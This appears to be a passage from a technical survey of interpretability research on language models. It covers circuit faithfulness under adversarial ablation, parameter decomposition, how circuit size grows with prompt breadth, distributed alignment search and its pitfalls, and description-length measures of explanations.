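*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits could not stand in for one another, the opposite of what Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded about theirs. But it varied the choices a researcher makes in the analysis, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words in the prompts. Circuits that differ because of the method may need a separate test of whether they are interchangeable.

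Low overlap with a known circuit can also be misleading. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit for the indirect object task that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests but shared no heads with the published circuit. Twelve of its fifteen components were MLPs. The published analysis left the MLPs running but didn't count them as part of the circuit, so only the other three components could have overlapped.

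### Ablating the rest in many combinations

The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide errors that cancel. Suppose component A raises the wrong answer's logit by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit that omits both passes the test. Ablating only B raises the logit by 3. Since B cancels A in the full model, an account of the model's computation should include both.

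In a comment on the LessWrong post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that small pruned circuits rely on this kind of cancellation. In a large network, a search can find important components whose effects cancel one another and leave them all out.

The remedy is to require the right output no matter which of the omitted components are ablated. With 20 omitted components there are about a million combinations, and a real circuit omits far more than 20. Researchers therefore test random combinations or search for a damaging one. The search, called adversarial ablation, assigns each omitted component a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact) and uses an optimizer to adjust the numbers until the output is as wrong as possible.

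The optimizer should be limited, because if it can choose a new combination for every prompt, it may exploit random noise and make even a good circuit fail. The same commenter recommended using one combination for a whole batch of prompts.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built adversarial ablation into a method for finding the components themselves. Their adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

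W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of the input lies along the direction v and outputs that amount along the direction u. Δ is whatever the pieces don't reproduce.

VPD is the third version of the approach. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The second, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used random ablations, and VPD added adversarial ones.

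Working with the weights avoids replacing the model's layers with learned features that may compute something different. In a toy model with a known circuit, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that this kind of feature dictionary can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives a wrong explanation even though the output stays the same.

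In VPD, a second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method can multiply a piece by any number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be partly or fully ablated. The training loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under the most damaging ablations found |
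| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under random ablations |
| Importance minimality | Marking many pieces as important at a token |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many tokens, which may combine unrelated jobs |
| Leftover | A large Δ |

If the reconstruction didn't have to hold under many combinations of ablated pieces, a useless decomposition could score perfectly. It could have a separate piece for every training prompt, built to reproduce the model's output on that prompt alone. Each piece would work when all the others were ablated, but together they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The reconstruction terms rule this out because leaving some of the other pieces on would ruin the output.

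Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, and the average token needed 205 of them (2.1%). A piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and a piece of an MLP matrix contains 3,840, so 205 pieces amount to roughly 1–3% of those 28 million weights.

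Using only the pieces marked as important for each token, the reconstruction had a prediction loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

The pieces seem to correspond to working parts of the model. When the researchers changed the direction in which one piece writes, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

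### Six pieces or 150

To find a circuit for one prediction, the researchers kept the pieces fixed and searched for the fewest that still produced the right token. They ran this search once with the other pieces simply ablated and once with random and adversarial ablations of them.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability in the intact model | Pieces, simple ablation | Pieces, adversarial ablation |
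|---|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| The prince lost | his | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| < u , v | > | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six-piece circuit for "her" is easy to understand, but it fails under adversarial ablation. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost" by promoting pronouns. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". With the rest of the model ablated, it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the intact model. Under adversarial ablation, the probability falls below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the other parts of the model that would predict something else.

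The bracket example shows that simple ablation can mislead. In the intact model, removing the circuit's attention output pieces in one layer lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit, with everything else ablated, leaves the probability at about 1. A researcher using only that test would conclude that the layer didn't matter. Under adversarial ablation, removing these pieces lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

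The larger circuits are only approximate. When the rest of the model is simply ablated, the 150-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000, so it doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty. The search had rewarded predicting the right token rather than matching the model's output. Under adversarial ablation, the probability is 0.443, below the full model's 0.586.

These circuits also faced a fairly weak attack of only four optimization steps. Longer attacks on the whole decomposition did much more damage, raising the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. A stronger attack during pruning would probably require more than 150 pieces, but some of the extra pieces might only block noise that never affects the model in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how strong the attack should be, so a circuit size measured this way should be reported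 with the number of optimization steps and the limits on the optimizer.

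## One prompt or the whole task: how the count grows with breadth

The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her" covers one prediction, while the 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation cover a whole class of problems. The two counts would measure different things even if they used the same model and the same unit. A per-prompt circuit contains the components that produce the behavior on a single prompt. The circuit for the average prompt contains the components with the highest attribution scores after averaging over many prompts, and most published circuits are this type. The union of the per-prompt circuits contains every component that appears in at least one of them.

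### How the union grows

Suppose 50 components act on every prompt, and 2,000 others each act on 2% of prompts. A single prompt then uses 50 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 90 components on average. Over N prompts, the expected size of the union is

U(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

where pᵢ is the share of prompts on which component i acts, and the sum runs over all components. The term (1 − pᵢ)^N is the chance that none of the N prompts uses component i. The formula assumes independently drawn prompts, but the components can act together in any pattern.

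| Prompts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the union | 90 | 416 | 1,785 | 2,045 | 2,050 |

The circuit for the average prompt is also different. If every component that acts on a prompt contributes equally, the 50 shared components rank first, and a circuit of only those has a faithfulness of 50/90, or 0.56. Raising this to 0.9 takes 1,550 of the other components, for a total of 1,600, although a typical prompt uses only 90. A faithfulness curve can therefore have a long tail even if each prompt needs few components, because different prompts need different ones.

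If the union levels off, the researcher has probably found nearly everything that this kind of prompt uses. The union would level off almost at once for a compact algorithm, but for a bag of heuristics it would level off only after the prompts had covered most of the rules. If the union is still rising, its size depends on how many prompts the researcher tried. The number of components that have appeared on exactly one prompt, divided by N, estimates how many new components the next prompt will add. In the example, about 541 components appear exactly once in 100 prompts, so the next prompt should add about five.

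Search errors can also make the union grow. Suppose the same 50 edges in GPT-2 small produce the behavior on every prompt, but each search also returns 40 random edges from the other 32,441. The average per-prompt circuit again has 90 edges, but the union reaches about 3,800 edges after 100 prompts and 23,000 after 1,000. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the prompts need different components.

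### Circuits for single exam questions

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, searched for per-prompt circuits in the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 386,713 edges. Their prompts included multiple-choice exam questions in nine subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The counterfactual kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit had to account for how the model relates the question to the options. Their score equals faithfulness when faithfulness is between 0 and 1, but it penalizes overshooting, so a circuit with faithfulness 1.4 scores 0.6.

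On astronomy questions, ranking the edges by EAP-IG on the question alone did no better than choosing edges at random until the circuit had about 100,000 edges. Wu and Barez therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They ranked the edges separately for each of the ten versions, built ten circuits of the same size, and kept the one that scored best on the original question. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, the selected circuits scored 0.6 on average. The ranking from the original question alone needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach that score.

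Picking the best of ten circuits by their score on a question, then reporting that same score, favors circuits that scored well by chance. To measure this effect, Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits of each size and kept the best. The best random circuits scored near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so this kind of luck explains little of the 0.6. Selection might still raise the score more when the ten circuits contain many useful edges, because their scores can then vary more. A stricter test would choose the circuit with one counterfactual and score it with another.

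They also ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model running, which gave scores of only about 0.1–0.2 on the exam questions. But ablating circuits from the plain ranking gave equally low scores, so this test doesn't show that the smaller circuits are better.

The 1.3% figure is an upper bound for one question and is a poor guide to how many edges the whole exam needs. The nine subjects have 1,595 questions, and if their circuits shared no edges, 78 questions would use up every edge in the model. The circuits must overlap, and a smaller experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small gives an idea of how much. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each, one for the whole task and six from individual prompts. All seven had 66 edges in common, whereas seven random sets of that size would almost certainly have none.

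### Which components recur

Li and Subramani measured this overlap in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, and defined each per-prompt circuit as the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task circuit contains every component that appears in at least P% of the per-prompt circuits, where P is a consensus threshold.
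Setting P to 100 keeps only the components common to all prompts, while requiring just one prompt gives the union.

Their measure of reuse is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that the task circuit covers. In the worked example, it would be 50/90, or 56%, at any threshold above 2%. They also measured a specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. These are the results at P = 50%:

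| Unit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The heads and MLP layers recur across prompts, but it is hard to tell from them which task the model is doing. The neurons are specific to the task but rarely recur.

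The high figure for heads and MLP layers is partly due to the small number of units. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components. On addition prompts, nearly all of them were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers chosen from the same 26 share at least 22.

The low reuse of neurons implies that the union of the per-prompt circuits is large. With a reuse of 3.9%, about 96% of the average per-prompt circuit consists of neurons that appear on fewer than half of the prompts. Filling those places takes at least 1.9 times as many neurons as one circuit holds, so the union over 1,000 prompts includes at least 19% of the model's MLP neurons, compared with 10% for one prompt. The true union is probably much larger. However, 10% is more than 20,000 neurons, whereas roughly 200 were enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and many of the lower-ranked neurons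 may be included by mistake. Reuse was much lower for neurons than for heads and MLP layers at every circuit size tested, but even the smallest size, 1%, is over 2,000 neurons.

The few neurons that do recur usually matter. Ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, by about half the model's original accuracy on average. The indirect object task was an exception, and an experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the prompts, and the model still got every answer right. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The per-prompt sets were also several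 times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a consensus circuit can describe what the prompts have in common and miss what determines the answer.

### Families of prompts within one task

A task may also contain groups of prompts that the model handles differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run of the model. The method starts with the components that write the answer, then looks for the earlier outputs that made each attention head attend where it did. Each edge in the circuit is a signal, one direction in a component's output that a head's attention depends on.

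| Task | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 85 nodes, 154 edges | 76 nodes, 147 edges | 87 nodes, 215 edges |
| Gendered pronoun | 27 nodes, 28 edges | 33 nodes, 52 edges | 8 nodes, 7 edges |

The method checks that removing the signals would change where a head attends, but it doesn't require the circuit to reproduce the answer, so these averages per prompt aren't circuit sizes at a stated faithfulness. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

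Franco and colleagues then compared circuits for indirect object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. The circuits fell into two groups by name order in GPT-2 small, but formed smaller groups by wording in Pythia-160M.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many heads, but one name mover receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signals mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are tentative. The difference may help explain why Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit did better on one name order than the other. It also means that the number of signals in the union can keep rising even when the number of heads levels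 off.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit for one variant of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the relevant item. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, and 200 more to test it. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

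Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Of these pairs, 101 came from one task, in which the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. All nine pairs from the task of continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions.

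A high average faithfulness can hide this kind of difference. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges (98%) also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it seems to be mostly a union of the two. Each circuit had about 80,000 edges, which was evidently enough for both. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar scores don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

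### Different edges, same computation

The 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models show the opposite pattern, because they have different edges but do the same thing. The team ran three searches for each model in each of five conditions, using fresh prompts each time. The conditions were four bands of word frequency and a control set that mixed all four.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either one, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. At about 2,250 edges per circuit, a second search would add about 1,000 edges to the union if it used words from the same band and about 1,045 if it used words from a different one. Nearly all of the growth would therefore occur even if word frequency stayed the same.

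Accuracy depended heavily on the consensus threshold. Edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. The threshold had to drop to three of the five conditions to recover at least 99% in the four larger models. If several routes work and the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily, a strict threshold can discard most of the useful edges, while the union counts every route.

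In the largest model, circuits for rarer words transferred better to more common words (92.1% accuracy) than the reverse (71.7%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. Size can't explain the 86 cases where Rai and colleagues found that transfer worked in only one direction, because those circuits all had the same share of edges. But a harder variant could still use the easier one's mechanism plus some extra edges, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

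The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Copying a word takes the same steps whether the word is rare or common, while finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first.

### Telling variety from search noise

The simplest check is to repeat the search for each prompt, using paraphrases or a fresh sample of similar prompts, and keep only the edges that recur. In the earlier example with 40 random edges per search, keeping edges that appear in at least two of three searches would leave about 15 false edges in the union after 100 prompts, instead of nearly 3,800. This works only if the errors are independent, because errors caused by a bias in the ranking method would recur in every search. Requiring edges to recur can also remove real edges that have substitutes.

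The same method has to find all the circuits being combined. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP layers from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 23% on the same task, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Pooling circuits from both methods would make the union grow for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found only for one group of prompts help that group more than others. They added these edges to the edges common to all groups. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the group where they had found the edges and by 73 points on the other groups. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

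They ran the same tests on the small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules, where they knew that the mechanisms differed:

| Measure | Copying, by word frequency | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap between repeated searches | 39–80% | 79% |
| Edge overlap between conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, as a share of their benefit at home | 81–97% | −6% |

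The overlap between circuits from different conditions is hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits from repeated searches overlap. An overlap of 37% would suggest separate mechanisms if repeated searches agreed on 79% of edges, but not if they agreed on only 39%. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling test prompts, so their estimate doesn't include variation between searches. This variation may not matter much for transfer, because repeated searches in the copying study produced circuits that worked almost equally well on each other's prompts.

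These tests can still miss real variety. The copying study could reliably detect a same-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Its search kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two groups of prompts could use the same edge at different positions and appear identical. The search also would not distinguish two signals that travel along the same edge, which is the kind of difference Franco and colleagues found between the two name orders.

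## Counting dimensions instead of components

Researchers can also measure the size of a mechanism by counting dimensions. Partway through an indirect object prompt, for example, a model may have computed whether the repeated name came first or second and stored the result in a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers can look for the smallest number of directions, k, along which the vector's values must be swapped between two runs to make the model behave as if the result were different.

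### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and patches activations along trained directions.

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and has an intermediate variable, such as "the repeated name came first".
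2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save its activity at one layer and token. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix, which gives the same vectors in new coordinates.
4. Copy k of the new coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the model finish.
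5. Train the rotation, with the model's own weights frozen, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.
6. Report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

When k is 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

where v is a direction of length 1.

A two-neuron network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" by rotating its inputs by 20 degrees, adding the results and outputting "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. On the base input (0, 1) the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Giving the base the source's value of x₁ should change the output to "true". But copying only the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If the researcher first undoes the rotation,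 each coordinate equals one input, and copying the first coordinate gives the correct output.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable for each pair. In a layer of 16 neurons, giving each variable 1, 2 or 8 dimensions produced an IIA of 0.88, 0.97 or 1.00, where chance is 0.5. The best assignment of whole neurons found by brute force reached 0.60. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training examples. The number of dimensions, like circuit size, is hard to interpret without the accuracy reached.

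### Learning k in Alpaca

DAS must be rerun for each value of k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the need for these reruns with Boundless DAS, which trains the boundaries of the subspace along with the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions. They prompted the model to say yes only if a price fell between two bounds, and it was right 85% of the time.

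Of the four algorithms tested, the one that checks the price against the lower bound reached an IIA of 0.90, and the one that checks it against both bounds reached 0.86. The other two, which store the midpoint of the range or the range itself, peaked at 0.70 and 0.72, not far above the roughly 0.60 that random rotations gave for them. The subspace for the lower-bound check also reached an IIA of 0.95 on a price range that the training had not included.

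Each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 205–410. A yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension, so these subspaces may also hold other information, or may hold the variable redundantly.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a Llama model with random weights. The IIA reached 69% in places, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but it fell to zero in every test under new conditions.

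### Results from the current benchmark

The MIB benchmark has a track for finding variables, separate from its circuit track. In one test, the variable is the carried digit in addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In another test, the variable is a city's country, continent or language. Half of that test's swaps should change the answer and half should not, so a subspace that also encodes the city's other attributes scores lower.

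These are IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last column gives the better of two entries from the only team in this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task. Both entries added non-linear functions to DAS during training.

| Variable | Whole vector | Selected coordinates | DAS | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 53 | 68 | 75 | 84 |
| City's country | 47 | 53 | 58 | 70 |
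| City's language | 47 | 58 | 63 | 72 |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 46 | 66 | 77 | 81 |
| Carried digit | 35 | 47 | 54 | 53 |

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best overall, which they expected because it is the only one of their methods that trains its directions on the hypothesized algorithm. Results were much weaker for the carried digit. DAS reached only 65% in Llama's best layer, and every method was at chance in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. A model that adds by rotating the number helix wouldn't need a separate carry.

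The track scores how closely the results of the swaps match the algorithm's predictions and does not directly reward a smaller k. It therefore shows which variables a method can find, but not the fewest dimensions those variables need.

### Directions that work through a dormant route

Swapping activations along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the model never uses that direction to carry the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

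Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the difference in the first unit switches on the second. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where they used DAS to look for the order of the two names in indirect object prompts. One direction in the hidden neurons of the ninth layer's MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Yet swapping all of that MLP's neurons raised the logit difference by 8%. The MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the rest of the model. After Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5%. A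 direction in the residual stream held up much better, with a reduction of 140.7% before a similar correction and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion", but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the correction would also reject the third unit of the toy network, even though that unit carries the signal. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction has no effect either. Without that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

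They also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a finding, because the MLP direction had an IIA of about 4%, compared with 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as a measure because several components often share a signal. Three components that each shift the logit difference by half could together reverse the answer, even if none could alone.

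The reply shows that the correction is unreliable by itself, but it doesn't explain why one direction has a much larger effect than the whole MLP. The paired prompts differed only in the order of the names, so swapping the whole MLP should have transferred that order if the MLP normally passed it on. The MLP could contain two signals that cancel, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. Either way, a low dimension count doesn't distinguish the doubtful direction from the better-supported one, since both count as 1.

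*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. Consider a false rule of English in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A model may have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb. Suppose the gender coordinate is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Along the direction halfway between these two, replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" adds 3 to both coordinates. The verb coordinate goes from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are".

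The model would appear to follow a rule it never uses. Sutter and colleagues found such features in models trained on agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A sensible control is to run the same search for a false rule and see how high its IIA gets, much as the nonsense task was used to test pruning.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Rotations can miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, so some researchers use more flexible maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix, which is still a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task if maps are not restricted to linear ones.

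One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden vectors. A flexible enough map can then in effect identify the input from its vector, compute the variable itself and choose a new vector that leads to the desired output. In their experiments, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect object task in language models with random weights. Any dimension count from such a map would be meaningless, because the map could create the variable and put it wherever the researcher wanted.

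Requiring the maps to be linear removes the problem, but this may miss non-linear variables. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so we may learn something about the model from the complexity of the map. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

This matters for the shared task, where Arad and colleagues warn that the non-linear entries may have learned variables that the model doesn't use. The result for the carried digit is mildly reassuring, because the simpler of the two entries did no better on it than ordinary DAS. This suggests that this entry, at least, can't find just any variable it is asked to find.

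### One direction, many neurons

Even a direction that passes every check can depend on a huge number of components. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 229,000 MLP neurons have written to the 4,096-dimensional residual stream by the middle of the model. Their contribution to the coordinate along a direction v is

Σ aᵢ (v · wᵢ)

where aᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢ is the fixed vector it writes. Suppose 3,000 neurons each add 0.001 to this coordinate when a variable is true. Swapping the coordinate transfers the whole shift of 3 at once, so the variable has one dimension. Reproducing 90% of the shift with neurons takes 2,700 of them.

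A neuron writes along only one direction, so a variable that MLP neurons spread over k dimensions needs at least k neurons. The number of dimensions sets no upper limit on the number of neurons. The number helix has nine dimensions, for example, but keeping 80% accuracy on addition in GPT-J took 4,587 neurons.

GPT-2 small provides some direct evidence of this. The residual stream direction for name order had an IIA of about 70%, and much of the signal came from the attention heads in the ninth layer. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each of those heads alone, every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, and the score approached its ceiling only with all 12 heads. This doesn't show that all 12 matter equally, because IIA counts only reversed answers, so a head that supplied 40% of the necessary shift would still score zero.

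A direction also takes many more numbers to specify than a neuron. A neuron can be identified by its layer and position, while a direction in this stream takes 4,096 numbers. Each variable in Alpaca takes about 0.8–1.7 million, and the full rotation that Wu and colleagues trained to find these variables has 16.8 million.

### Where a variable is and how the model computes it

A low-dimensional subspace that passes these checks on new prompts is good evidence of where the model carries a variable. It gives little information about how the model computed the variable, and even when IIA is perfect, the model may not have computed it yet.

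Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, an older language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesized algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The IIA was 1.00 when each variable had 256 of the 768 dimensions.

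They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation. This rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.98, so the subspace held the two words and the model could still compare them later. The same test on the network that compared pairs of objects scored about 0.51, close to chance, so that network had replaced the objects with a representation of whether they were equal.

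In Alpaca, the swaps similarly locate a signal for whether the price is above the lower bound, but they don't show how the earlier layers compare the two numbers. To learn that, a researcher would have to trace which heads and neurons write to the subspace and what they read, which means counting components again.

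## Measuring an explanation in bits and in proof length

Counting components gives a neuron and a direction in the residual stream equal weight, although the direction takes far more numbers to write down. Measuring both in bits puts them on one scale. This measure also adds bits for whatever the explanation leaves out, so an explanation can't score well just by being short.

### The two-part code

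The minimum description length principle (MDL) prefers the explanation with the smallest total

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation H, and |D:H| is the number of further bits needed to write down the data D given H. An outcome with probability p under H takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain outcome takes 0 bits and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) computed both parts for small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. One task was to predict the next letter in strings such as "aaabbb", which have as many b's as a's. The researchers started from a network that solves the task perfectly and used a search to modify it under different objectives.

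| Objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 460 | 1,498 | 1,958 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 |

The two conventional penalties produced networks that fit the training strings slightly better but took three to four times as many bits to write down. Both networks also assigned zero probability to some letters that occurred in the test strings, and encoding those letters would take infinitely many bits without a correction.

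The number of weights alone would be a poor measure of |H|, because a single weight with enough decimal places could store the whole training set. Abudy and colleagues therefore write each weight as a fraction and add the length of that fraction to |H|. The weight 0.1 adds little because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 adds more because it equals 1,117/50,000.

### Naming the edges of a circuit

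Suppose someone already has GPT-2 small and wants to know which k of its 32,491 edges form a circuit. The cost of naming them is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets:

log₂ (32,491 choose k)

These are the costs for three circuits from Elimadi's standard version of the model:

| Edges kept | Faithfulness | Bits to name them | Bits per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 6,400 | 6.4 |
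| 4,000 | 0.90 | 17,500 | 4.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 32,500 | 2.0 |

Giving each edge its own number would take about 15 bits per edge. The list here needs fewer bits because the order of its edges doesn't matter. At 16,000 edges, the list is no shorter than recording a yes or no for every edge in the model.

Measuring in bits can change how large a difference looks. Elimadi's adversarial model first reached 95% faithfulness at 2,000 edges, compared with 16,000 for the standard model. Naming 2,000 edges takes about 10,800 bits, and naming eight times as many edges takes only three times as many bits.

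The second part of the code needs an error measured in bits. Faithfulness isn't measured in bits, but KL divergence is if the logarithms are in base 2. It is then the average number of extra bits needed to record an answer drawn from the model's distribution, using a code designed for the circuit's distribution.

For example, suppose the divergence is 0.10 bits per prompt with 1,000 edges and 0.08 with 4,000. The larger circuit takes about 11,000 more bits to name and saves 0.02 bits per prompt, so it shortens the total description only after about 550,000 prompts. The best circuit size therefore depends on how much data the explanation has to cover. If the explanation only has to cover which of two names the model prefers on 200 prompts, even the smaller circuit takes more bits to name than the answers take to write down, which is at most 200.

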